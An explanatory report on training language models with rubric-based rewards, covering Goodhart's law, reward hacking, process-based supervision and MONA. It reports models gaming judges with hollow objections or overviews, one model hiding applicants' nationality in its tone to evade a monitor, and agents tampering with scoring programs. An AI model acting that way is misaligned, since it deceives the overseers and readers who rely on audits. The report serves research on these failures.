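# What happens to reasoning audits when AI systems are trained to pass them

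## Reasoning audits and how they become training signals

A reasoning audit judges advice by how its author reasoned and supported it, because nobody can yet check how the advice turned out. Grant panels do this when they read research proposals, as do officials who review business cases before approving funding. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write policy memos, market analyses and research plans, and their developers can use audits as a training signal. A second model scores each piece of advice against a list of requirements, and training makes the first model more likely to write the kind of advice that scores well. The first model may learn to reason better this way, but it may also learn to produce signs of good reasoning, such as citations, stated assumptions and careful hedges, with little reasoning behind them. A reader who sees only the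 text can find it hard to tell which has happened.

### Advice without a result to check

Developers can train a model directly on whether its programs pass their tests, but advice on strategy, policy or research direction rarely has such a clear check. Suppose a government asks a language model for a memo on whether to fund a five-year retraining programme for workers in shrinking industries. The relevant employment figures arrive years after the decision, and the government never observes what would have happened if it had decided the other way. If the participants do find work, the cause may be the programme, a recovering economy or the determination of the people who signed up. The programme can succeed after a careless memo or fail after a careful one, so a single case is very weak evidence of the quality of the advice.

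In a 2022 essay on how to supervise AI systems, Ought, a research organisation that works on AI for reasoning, described outcome data as "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather for tasks such as forecasting over decades, policy and governance, institutional planning, and research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them). The essay contrasts two ways of building a business adviser. Developers could train a model on the returns from trades, product launches and hiring decisions, or they could train it to imitate choices that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has AI tools for examining each option thoroughly.

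People already trust much work because of the process behind it. Ought's examples are the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, and the age of the first stone tools, which archaeologists infer from the magnetic record in the surrounding sediment. These examples make a stronger case for this kind of trust than the retraining memo does. Engineers could test the telescope's modules on the ground, and physicists understand how minerals record a magnetic field, but no comparable body of knowledge supports a five-year forecast for a labour market.

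A process criterion is a requirement about the reasoning, such as "states its main assumptions", while an outcome criterion is about the result, such as "employment among participants rose by as much as the memo predicted".

Experts already audit AI-written advice using process criteria. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI systems that research a question and write up the answer. Specialists in management consulting score each response from 0 (absent or seriously flawed) to 3 (excellent) on five reasoning criteria, including data integrity (accurate facts and citations) and analytical rigour (a sound chain of reasoning without gaps). The designers intended the criteria to be distinct, but the scores correlate at about 0.60 on average. This may be because strong responses are strong in several respects, or because an expert's general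 impression of a response influences every score.

### Five criteria for one memo

Suppose a reviewer audits the retraining memo on five process criteria and weights each by importance. The weights below are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Weight | Enough to satisfy the wording | The quality behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a source for each factual claim | 2 | A reference follows every claim | The cited documents exist and support the claims |
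| States its main assumptions | 2 | The memo has a list headed "Assumptions" | The list includes those that would change the advice if they were false |
| Gives confidence levels for its predictions | 1 | A percentage stands beside each prediction | Predictions at 70% come true about seven times in ten |
| Presents the strongest opposing view | 2 | One paragraph contains objections | The paragraph contains the objection that informed opponents would press hardest |
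| Makes a recommendation that follows from the evidence | 3 | The findings lead into the advice with a "therefore" | Different findings would have led to different advice |

The third column describes form, which is whatever satisfies a criterion's wording. The fourth describes substance, the quality that the criterion's author wanted the form to indicate. When a civil servant writes the memo, form and substance tend to occur together, since someone who lists assumptions has usually thought about them. But that link comes from the habits of human authors, and the criterion's wording doesn't guarantee it.

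How well a written criterion can assess substance depends partly on what its author can specify in advance. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open scientific research problems, compared rubrics (weighted lists of criteria written for a task) with the opinions of scientists who read the resulting papers. The automated verdict on whether a submission had met the scientist's follow-up direction matched the expert's in all 41 cases, although the rubrics were written before any of the papers. That is a small sample, and these were conditions that a scientist could write down beforehand. Experts' judgments of quality and impact went beyond the rubrics. One expert complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it motivated the new study, which is a fault of substance even though the passage's form was correct. Two rubric items did bear on this point, one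 on whether published literature grounded the method's motivation and the other on how substantively the paper engaged with that literature. *Into the Unknown* concludes that rubrics can reliably check necessary conditions, but that judging scientific merit still needs an expert.

### From audit to reward

Turning such an audit into a training signal starts with a rubric, and developers rarely write thousands of rubrics by hand. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covered questions in medicine and science, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The method in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) instead turns experts' reasoning into written editorial standards that AI judges can apply. Its first application, to AI news reporting, focuses on the quality of cited sources and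 the neutrality of responses.

A judge then reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The judge can be a person, but in training it is nearly always another language model, because training requires many verdicts. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for evaluation with rubrics, includes a small training run of 50 steps on prompts with about seven criteria each. The judge's verdicts for the whole run cost roughly $12, far less than a panel of consultants would charge.

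The next step combines the verdicts into one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual calculation. Write w for a criterion's weight and g for the verdict on it, with g = 1 for yes and g = 0 for no. For a rubric of n criteria with positive weights,

score = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The score is the weight of the criteria that the answer passed, divided by the total weight, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the judge finds that the retraining memo meets every criterion except the one on the opposing view. Its score is

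(2×1 + 2×1 + 1×1 + 2×0 + 3×1) / (2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 3) = 8/10 = 0.8

This scoring is additive, so each pass earns its points regardless of the other criteria. All five criteria here are presence criteria, which reward a memo for containing something, but a rubric can also include absence criteria, which reward it for avoiding a fault. The full formula in Mahmoud and colleagues' paper handles absence criteria by giving the fault a negative weight and adding the size of that weight to the score when the judge finds no fault. If the memo's rubric also included "contains a false statistic" at −2, the total weight would be 12, and the memo would score 10/12 (0.83) if it avoided the fault and 8/12 (0.67) if it committed it. Every weight in the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues used was positive.

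Reinforcement learning, the last step, is training by reward. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several answers to the same prompt (eight in the *Autorubric* run), the judge scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If eight memos on the retraining programme average 0.6, the model becomes slightly more likely to write memos like the one that scored 0.8. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this over 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 scientific ones, going through each set five times. The whole procedure is called rubric-based reinforcement learning.

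The model receives only the score from the audit. Suppose another of the eight memos differs from the first by one added paragraph, which begins "Critics may object" and raises a complaint about paperwork that no serious opponent of the programme would lead with. A careful judge would fail this memo on the opposing view, but a hasty one would pass it, raising the score from 0.8 to 1.0, and training would reinforce the paragraph just as it would a formidable objection. Researchers call this kind of gain reward hacking, where the training score rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. To detect it, they need a reference score from a stronger or independent judge that training never uses. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models for this, and found that the training and reference scores diverged when the training judge was weak.

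### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered a version of this problem half a century ago. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an adviser in 1968, and one of his first tasks was to find out whether the public's demand for money followed a predictable pattern. The results, published in 1970, suggested that the quantity of money had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for abandoning direct limits on lending, since it could now expect to control the money supply through interest rates alone. The limits ended in 1971, and over the next two years broad money, the measure the Bank had preferred, grew far faster than the relation predicted.

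In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) puts much of the blame on the change of regime itself. Banks that were now free to compete bid so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. His critics blamed lax monetary policy. He was intrigued that the relation for narrow money, which excludes most interest-bearing deposits, held up through the same years, and that in other developed countries too, the relation for the central bank's chosen indicator almost always failed worst. At a conference in Australia in 1975, he turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote". In the memoir's wording, when a government "seeks to rely on a previously observed statistical regularity for control purposes", then "that regularity will collapse".

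Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives an older, milder wording of the law, that a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and suspects that Goodhart overstated the point for effect. In Steele's example, wedding ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less closely, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings. The correlation was real, but it depended on how people behaved when nobody was using it to control them.

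The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on the growing scrutiny of British universities, she warns that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, quotes her wording of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This extends the claim from monetary statistics to measures of any kind. Manheim gives the example of students who sit near the front, who tend to get better grades. If a teacher announced that seating would count towards the grade, grades would soon measure learning less well.

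In the memo's case, the worry is that sources and stated assumptions usually accompany careful work but don't make it careful, so training could add them without improving the work. Neither wording makes clear how much less informative the measure becomes. "Collapse" suggests that it becomes worthless, but a measure can cease to be good and still carry some information. That difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to rely on a memo.

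### Where opinions divide

Ought argues that people should reward good process because this lets AI help with long-range questions that have no outcome data, and because it gives the system no outcome measure to game. Others argue that Goodhart's law also applies to process criteria, so once training rewards a criterion, passing it is no longer evidence of the quality it was meant to measure. A third view is that a criterion remains useful as long as faking it is about as hard as doing the work.

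Much of this disagreement is about facts. Comparing training scores with reference scores can show whether models trained on rubrics score higher without producing better work. Other evidence can show whether a citation in a trained model's memo still leads to a document that supports the claim, and whether events the model calls "70% likely" still happen seven times in ten. Medicine, aviation, finance and science have audited people on process for decades, so their records can also help, though a surgeon or an accountant has motives and scruples that a training run lacks. The remaining design question is whether different scoring rules, or held-out checks whose verdicts are never used in training, can keep a pass informative after a model has learned what earns one.

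## The case for rewarding good reasoning

The fullest argument for training AI systems on their reasoning comes from Ought's 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, developers break a task into steps that people understand, then supervise each step directly. Developers of an outcome-based system optimise the whole for its final result and accept whatever internal steps emerge.

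MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data, is near the outcome end of the spectrum. One of its three neural networks predicts the next state of the game, but a person may not be able to interpret it, because training adjusts all three networks together to win reward and doesn't require that one to represent the game in a way people would recognise. At the process end, Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. For each study, the reviewer asks whether its participants resemble that person, whether it was a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. Someone can check each answer without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

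Their business adviser also has a version between the two extremes, which imitates decisions that people made with foresight alone and uses predicted long-term results only to choose among options that look about equally good. They expect most real systems to fall between the extremes too.

One reason they give for leaning towards process is that AI improves fastest where feedback arrives quickly. Developers can soon find out whether a system keeps people watching videos or persuades them in a short conversation, but not whether it correctly forecast a vaccine's effects over decades. Without intervention, AI would become much better at persuasion than at policy. If people can break a long task into short ones that make sense individually, they can supply demonstrations and feedback for each.

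The other reason is that outcome measures can be gamed. Profits, user ratings and similar measures can't fully separate what seems good from what is good, and a sufficiently capable system will raise the measure by whatever route is easiest, including tampering with the instruments that produce it. Ought also worries about lock-in, because developers can nearly always improve a single metric by training the whole system on it, which makes the separate parts less meaningful. One reader replied that companies running process-based systems would face strong pressure to train them this way.

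However, the supervisor's approval is also a measure. Ought's adviser learns to choose options that look good to a supervisor in advance, so the scheme depends on how well the supervisor can use AI tools to tell good options from ones that only look good. It also assumes that the supervisor evaluates the steps, whereas a judge with a rubric usually sees only the finished memo.

### Approving steps before they have effects

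Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI, took up the idea under the name "process-based supervision". In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes explains why the pitch first struck him as "almost a shell game". Suppose an AI is working on cheaper laser sensors for cars and prints "Step 1 is to list the technical approaches". Although this step looks like part of a process, it is the outcome of thinking that nobody observed. After a long exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes concluded that the safety benefit doesn't come from visible reasoning.

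On his reading, the AI thinks for a limited time without access to the live internet or to people, then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. In a small share of cases, the developers stop it there, and an auditor judges how reasonable the step looks without carrying it out. That judgment is the only training signal, and it applies only to what the AI did since its previous step. Even if the AI spent five hours brainstorming in ways no human could follow, the procedure would still count as process-based supervision.

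The procedure addresses the danger that an AI might gain a little money or influence improperly, do better at its task as a result, and be rewarded by developers who never noticed. Repeated over training, this would make it bolder. If rewards never depend on a step's real-world effects, training can't reinforce an improper step for having worked. The danger would remain if a developer rewarded both well-presented reasoning and results.

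Researchers at Google DeepMind later turned this idea into an algorithm. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, whose title stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, compare what two kinds of training push an AI to maximise when it takes a step:

ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are rewards for later steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. A₁ is an overseer's advance estimate of how much the step improves the AI's prospects. Any planning that training encourages therefore has to make sense to the overseer.

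One of their experiments shows why this differs from auditing text. A language model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps, first rewriting each application without the applicant's nationality and then deciding from the rewritten version alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. In this report's terms, it applied an absence criterion, which models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA both met almost perfectly. But the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio as very low, while for an otherwise identical English teacher it stressed how little income was left over. When the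 researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

The monitor had little to do with this difference. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The difference came from whether the reward for the final decision could shape the earlier rewriting. This is good evidence for Byrnes's account, though the researchers designed the task to elicit the problem.

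MONA offers much less protection for a single memo. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't prevent reward hacking within one step, and that the AI still has an incentive to make a human rater believe an action will turn out well. Writing a memo is a single step if the audit looks only at the finished text. Byrnes likewise accepts that his version trains an AI to propose steps that look better than they are. He agrees with Karnofsky that this is far less dangerous than an AI that learns to seize power, but it is the main risk for a government relying on the memo.

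Byrnes also expects this approach to make AI much less useful. If an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier about the temperature used to treat its steel, an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell whether the question is important. And if the AI proposes buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of the rules, the auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure. An audit that rewards admissions of uncertainty has the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that MONA may reduce performance, and think that current systems probably don't need it.

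### Step-by-step feedback in mathematics

The first experiments on process feedback used problems whose answers developers could check, so that they could compare it directly with feedback on outcomes. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of a language model trained on school arithmetic. One learned to imitate complete human solutions, and the other learned only from whether its final answers were correct. They gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3% and 23.5% of the time respectively. But among solutions with correct answers, human raters found a faulty step in 11.4% of those from the model trained on human solutions and 19.8% of those from the model trained on final answers. The raters disagreed enough that the plausible ranges for these two figures overlap.

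One model was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the right answer, 12. Training on final answers did not penalize such sentences.

The researchers also trained reward models, which score solutions so that other models can learn from the scores. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning the first step that was incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the right answer. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct agreed with these step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses a similar effect. A checking model is rewarded only for correctly judging whole solutions, but it also gets better at judging individual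 steps.

Process feedback had a clearer advantage on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60, but if one of them falls to 0.05, the score drops to about 0.03. A single bad step can therefore ruin a solution's score, whereas a memo scored by adding up points loses only the points for the criterion it fails.

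For each test problem, the reward model trained on process feedback picked the solution it rated highest from up to 1,860. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of problems, and its lead over a model trained on final answers grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the final-answer model. The two models were trained on different data, but process feedback also did better in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both.

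The growing lead is encouraging for the process view. If the reward model had given high scores to certain bad solutions, searching through more candidates would have turned up more of them. But Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions on these scores, so it could not learn what earned a high score. They present the result as a case where safer training does not mean a weaker system, and add that nobody knows how far it extends beyond mathematics.

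### Gains from rubrics and checklists

Rubrics extend the idea to subjects where checking the final answer isn't enough. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, with a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, giving the rewards. In the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, rather than adding up weighted verdicts on each criterion. This led to relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with training on the same judge's ratings without a rubric.

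GPT-4o-mini also judged the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may reflect its scoring biases. The smaller gain on the science questions is harder to explain this way because they were multiple choice. It suggests that training on rubrics taught the model more than how to score well with the judge.

A further experiment tested why the rubrics helped. On HealthBench questions held out from training, a model scored 23.9% after training on plain ratings and 32.0% after training on rubrics that another model wrote without seeing a reference answer. Rubrics written with a reference answer raised the score to 35.9%, about the same as human-written ones (34.8%). Detailed criteria therefore helped even without a reference answer, but a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

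This matters for reasoning audits because "cites its sources" and "states its assumptions" are general criteria too. Many of the successful criteria were about content. For a question on treating a patient with severely acidic blood, the rubric's essential criteria included recommending about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. That criterion checks the answer, so its author must already know roughly what the answer should be. A rubric for the retraining memo can't include "recommends funding the programme" unless someone has already settled the question.

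*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method for everyday requests to a chatbot. A large model read several answers of varying quality to each request and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. It then scored new answers item by item, with help from short programs on items that code could check, and a smaller model learned to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. On InFoBench, which tests how well models follow detailed instructions, the smaller model's score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. When the large model scored answers without a checklist, training lowered the smaller model's score to 76.1%. The checklist method improved results on all five benchmarks the researchers tried, although a specialised reward model beat it by a wide margin on one.

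In early versions, some models learned to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, a failure that is relevant to advice. They apparently did this because the overview met enough of the checklist items. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context, and gave it the maximum weight.

### From valid steps to sound advice

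The strongest evidence that process feedback improves reasoning comes from studies of mathematics, where annotators checked whether each step was correct. Few advice rubrics include such a check. A memo can meet the criterion "states its main assumptions" just by listing assumptions, even if its reasoning is poor. The criterion would be closer to the mathematical check if graders had to judge whether the memo's forecast still held when one of those assumptions failed.

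Uesato and colleagues expected mathematics to be a special case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other kinds of work, a bad step can help win a good rating. For example, a memo that overstates the evidence for retraining may well be more persuasive than an honest one.

Checking whether a step is valid is also harder outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes extensions of step-by-step reward models to AI agents, whose individual actions aren't clearly right or wrong. These methods estimate the value of each action from the eventual outcome. That doesn't work for a five-year employment forecast, whose outcome won't be known for years. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that even where step labels exist, models trained directly on a learned step-checker can exploit its errors.

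Ought's literature review suggests a partial way around this. An auditor can already check whether a cited trial followed workers of similar age from shrinking industries, whether it compared them with people who received no training, and whether the memo copied its result correctly, even though the auditor can't check whether the retraining programme will work. Someone still has to judge how much weight to give a trial from another country and whether the local economy will need the new skills in five years. On those questions, a judge may have little to go on except how reasonable the memo sounds.

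## The case that a rewarded check stops being evidence

A pass on the criterion "states its main assumptions" is useful to a memo's reader only if careless authors fail it more often than careful ones. Critics of training on process criteria argue that rewarding a model for passing erodes this difference, because its careless memos start to pass too.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, illustrates the point with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers on a street corner and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first person to succeed does speak French. Bob uses the same test but advertises the phrase and the prize on a poster. A passer-by who can't speak French asks ChatGPT for the translation and collects the money. Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French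 than anyone else on the street. Training on a rubric resembles Bob's poster because it rewards any text that passes.

### What a reader learns from a pass

Some invented numbers show how much a pass can lose. Call a memo sound if its reasoning has the quality that the audit's designers wanted to detect, and suppose that half of all memos are sound. Before training, 80% of sound memos pass the audit and so do 20% of unsound ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 4, which measures how strongly a pass favours soundness. Bayes' rule says that

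odds that a passing memo is sound = odds before the audit × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 4 to 1, so a passing memo is sound 80% of the time. Now suppose that after training 98% of sound memos pass and so do 90% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 98/90, or about 1.09, and a passing memo is sound only 52% of the time. If training also raised the share of sound memos to 70%, the figure would be 72%. For every 1,000 memos, the counts are:

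| | Sound memos that pass | Unsound memos that pass | Sound share of passing memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% |
| After training, same share sound | 490 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 52% |
| After training, more memos sound | 686 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 72% |

In the last row, the memos are better on average than they were before training, but the audit adds little. For a reader who knows that 70% of memos are sound, a pass raises confidence by only two points, compared with 30 before training. A passing memo is also more likely to be unsound than before. Training would have to make about 79% of memos sound for a passing memo to be 80% likely to be sound again. But a government that needs many memos now gets 686 sound ones through the audit instead of 400.

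A fail is still a useful warning that a memo is unsound. Before training, 20% of failing memos were sound, and in the second row 17% are. But only 60 memos in 1,000 now fail, so auditors rarely get this warning.

The pass rate is 94% in the second row and 96% in the third, so a developer who watched only that number could hardly tell whether the memos had improved. The change shows in the false-pass rate, the share of unsound memos that pass, which rises from 20% to 90%. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses this rate to measure how far a judge of AI agents has shifted towards rewarding form over outcome. That measurement relied on records of which attempts had truly failed, and nobody has such records for a five-year employment forecast.

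MacDermott applies the same arithmetic to tests of whether an AI system is aligned with its developers' wishes. If one system in ten is aligned, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, half of the systems that pass are aligned. MacDermott expects that training on the test would bring that share back down to about 10%, the share of all systems that were aligned to begin with. The example assumes that any misaligned system that fails the test could pass it after a small adjustment and still be misaligned.

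A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training can also change the share of systems that are aligned. A developer has to weigh that gain against the fall in the likelihood ratio, and either can be larger. The reply adds a worse possibility, that the likelihood ratio falls below 1 and passing counts against a system. Its example is a test that rewards systems for confessing few mistakes, which a dishonest system could pass more easily than an honest one with minor faults. The memo's criterion on sources could have the same problem if honest memos had a gap where no source existed and careless ones cited something loosely related.

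### Four ways a measure loses touch with its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its statistical link with the goal.

Selection on noise is called "regressional" Goodhart. A measure is the goal plus some error, so anyone who picks high scores also picks large errors. Suppose the quality of the retraining memos and the judge's errors are independent, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the top-scoring memo of eight will score about 20 points above the mean, but its quality will be only about 10 points above. Choosing that memo is still a good idea. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because a reader who knows the size of the errors can discount the score.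 *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether Goodhart's law was ever about this effect.

During training, a judge's random errors largely cancel out over thousands of prompts, but its consistent errors don't. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) concludes that an optimiser amplifies the judge's existing flaws and finds others. Its researchers also tried to improve their judge over six rounds. Changing the content of the rubric in rounds two to five made no progress, and the only gain came from constraining the order of the judge's output.

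A measure can also fail at extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer relate to storm damage as they usually do. Similarly, a civil servant's memo that lists ten assumptions may well reflect more thought than one that lists three. It doesn't follow that a list of sixty reflects even more, and the most important assumption may be hard to find in it.

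*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning experiment in which researchers rewarded a model only for surface features of its answers and monitored the training with a separate diagnostic score. Before training, the score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, and the answers were a mix of right and wrong. Afterwards, almost every answer scored about 0.99 and was wrong. The diagnostic depended mainly on length, which was also the feature that training pushed hardest, and the answers had reached the maximum length the model could generate. A judge that reads for content should be harder to satisfy than this reward, so the case shows how completely a check can saturate, but not how often that happens with rubrics.

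"Causal" effects arise when someone acts on a sign of quality instead of what causes the quality, as the teacher does by counting front-row seats towards the grade. Manheim also warns that such rewards can do harm, since students graded on how many questions they ask may ask some that get in the way of learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to AI training. If informative answers tend to be longer, a learned reward may be higher for longer answers, and selecting on that reward produces longer answers that are no better. The memo's list of assumptions has the same weakness, because training can produce the list directly.

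Manheim and Garrabrant's last kind, "adversarial", covers deliberate gaming by an agent with its own goals. Their example, which they treat as possibly apocryphal, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras for the reward. A model would be gaming the memo's audit in this sense if it wanted the programme funded and chose a weak objection so that the memo would pass without weakening the case for funding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect its models to be capable of such strategies, but warned that later models might be and that its findings might then no longer hold.

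Selection alone can produce the effects of noise and extremes. An official who picks the highest-scoring memo from a pile is exposed to both, even if none of the writers knew there would be an audit. Causal effects also require someone to change the thing being measured, but that person may not intend to cheat. Only adversarial effects require an agent whose goals conflict with the auditor's.

Rubric training is hard to place in this scheme. It looks causal because it changes the model's behaviour by reinforcing the sign, but Manheim and Garrabrant say that some cases where a regulator uses rewards to reshape an agent's goals are adversarial too. This implies that a pass can lose most of its value to a memo's reader even if the model has no goals of its own.

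### Lost information, worse advice and deception

Discussions of Goodhart's law often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the check has lost information, that the advice has become worse, and that the model is deceiving its readers. In the third row of the table, the check has lost nearly all its information although the advice has improved. In the second row, the quality of the advice is unchanged.

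El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) draw a similar line between useless and harmful optimisation in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call the law "weak" when pushing a measure further does nothing for the goal and "strong" when it damages the goal. They prove that the difference depends on how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very large amount. Chasing higher scores is less dangerous if a judge's errors stay within a few points than if the judge occasionally gives full marks to a terrible memo, because a long search is likely to find the memos that exploit the rare large errors.

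Definitions of reward hacking also differ on whether quality must fall. The one used so far requires only that the training score rise while quality stays flat. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out formally. Under it, the measure must start out correlated with the true goal, and optimising it must leave the model worse at that goal than the starting model. The second row of the table would count as reward hacking only under the broader definition. In the legal model, the check failed and the answers got worse together, as accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell while the diagnostic score rose.

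Neither a saturated check nor bad advice establishes deception. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that a wrong answer can be a deception or a mistake, depending on how it relates to the agent that produced it. The paragraph about paperwork in the retraining memo might be the best objection the model could find. If the same model readily produced a much stronger one when asked for it directly, that would be a reason for suspicion, though it could also mean that the model had learned which kind of paragraph passes. The same post cites clearer cases, in which AI agents tampered with the programs scoring their work and could later report that this was against the specification. The reasoning a model writes before answering might also help show intent, although *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that training directly on that reasoning could make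 it a less faithful record.

### When optimising a rubric could make advice worse

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true goal, could make things worse. They call a way of behaving a policy, and write J₁ for a policy's expected score on the proxy and J₂ for its expected score on the true goal. The pair of measures is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

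J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true score.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would get 2 points from those. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room that counts.

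The same reversal can occur under the memo's rubric when a judge credits form without substance. Suppose memo A meets four criteria in substance but offers only the paperwork complaint as its opposing view. Memo B presents the objection that informed opponents would press hardest, but omits confidence levels. A hasty judge gives A all 10 points and B 9. A reader who credits only substance gives A 8 and B 9. Training on the judge's scores would therefore favour the worse memo.

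Skalse and colleagues prove that if the model can adopt any policy at all, the only entirely safe proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true goal does and useless ones that score every policy the same. Roughly, this is because policies can mix behaviours in any proportion. A model might write memos like A 51% of the time instead of 50%. If the relative value of two behaviours differs even slightly between the proxy and the true goal, some small shift in the mixture will raise the proxy score and lower the true score. The problem remains if the model is restricted to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. Restricting it to a finite list of policies does allow some useful safe proxies, as with the robot's eight possible combinations of rooms.

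This result is strong evidence that reward hacking can happen, but weak evidence that it will. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even when training is very unlikely to find the damaging switch. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that up to 2022 reward hacking could usually be avoided in practice with some care. Still, their result means that sensible criteria alone don't make a rubric safe. Even an unhackable rubric would not solve the reader's problem, because it stops distinguishing between memos once all of them pass.

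### When a saturated check has done its job

The best reply to the critics is that a check everyone passes may have achieved its purpose. Software now corrects the spelling in most reports, so correct spelling no longer helps readers identify careful authors. But the reports are better spelled, and nobody would want the errors back just to make spelling informative again. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes a similar argument about AI systems. If developers could make every system satisfy some desirable property by construction, a test for that property would become useless, but the chance of getting a good system on the first attempt would rise.

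Whether the reply holds depends on what a pass guarantees. The same post suggests asking whether a measure only approximates the goal or is an exact requirement that covers part of it. Spelling is an exact requirement, because correct spelling isn't a sign of some further quality that could be missing. In the memo, "every cited document exists" comes close to an exact requirement if the judge looks up the documents. "Has a list headed 'Assumptions'" is only a sign of the thinking that readers want, so they may gain nothing when every memo has one.

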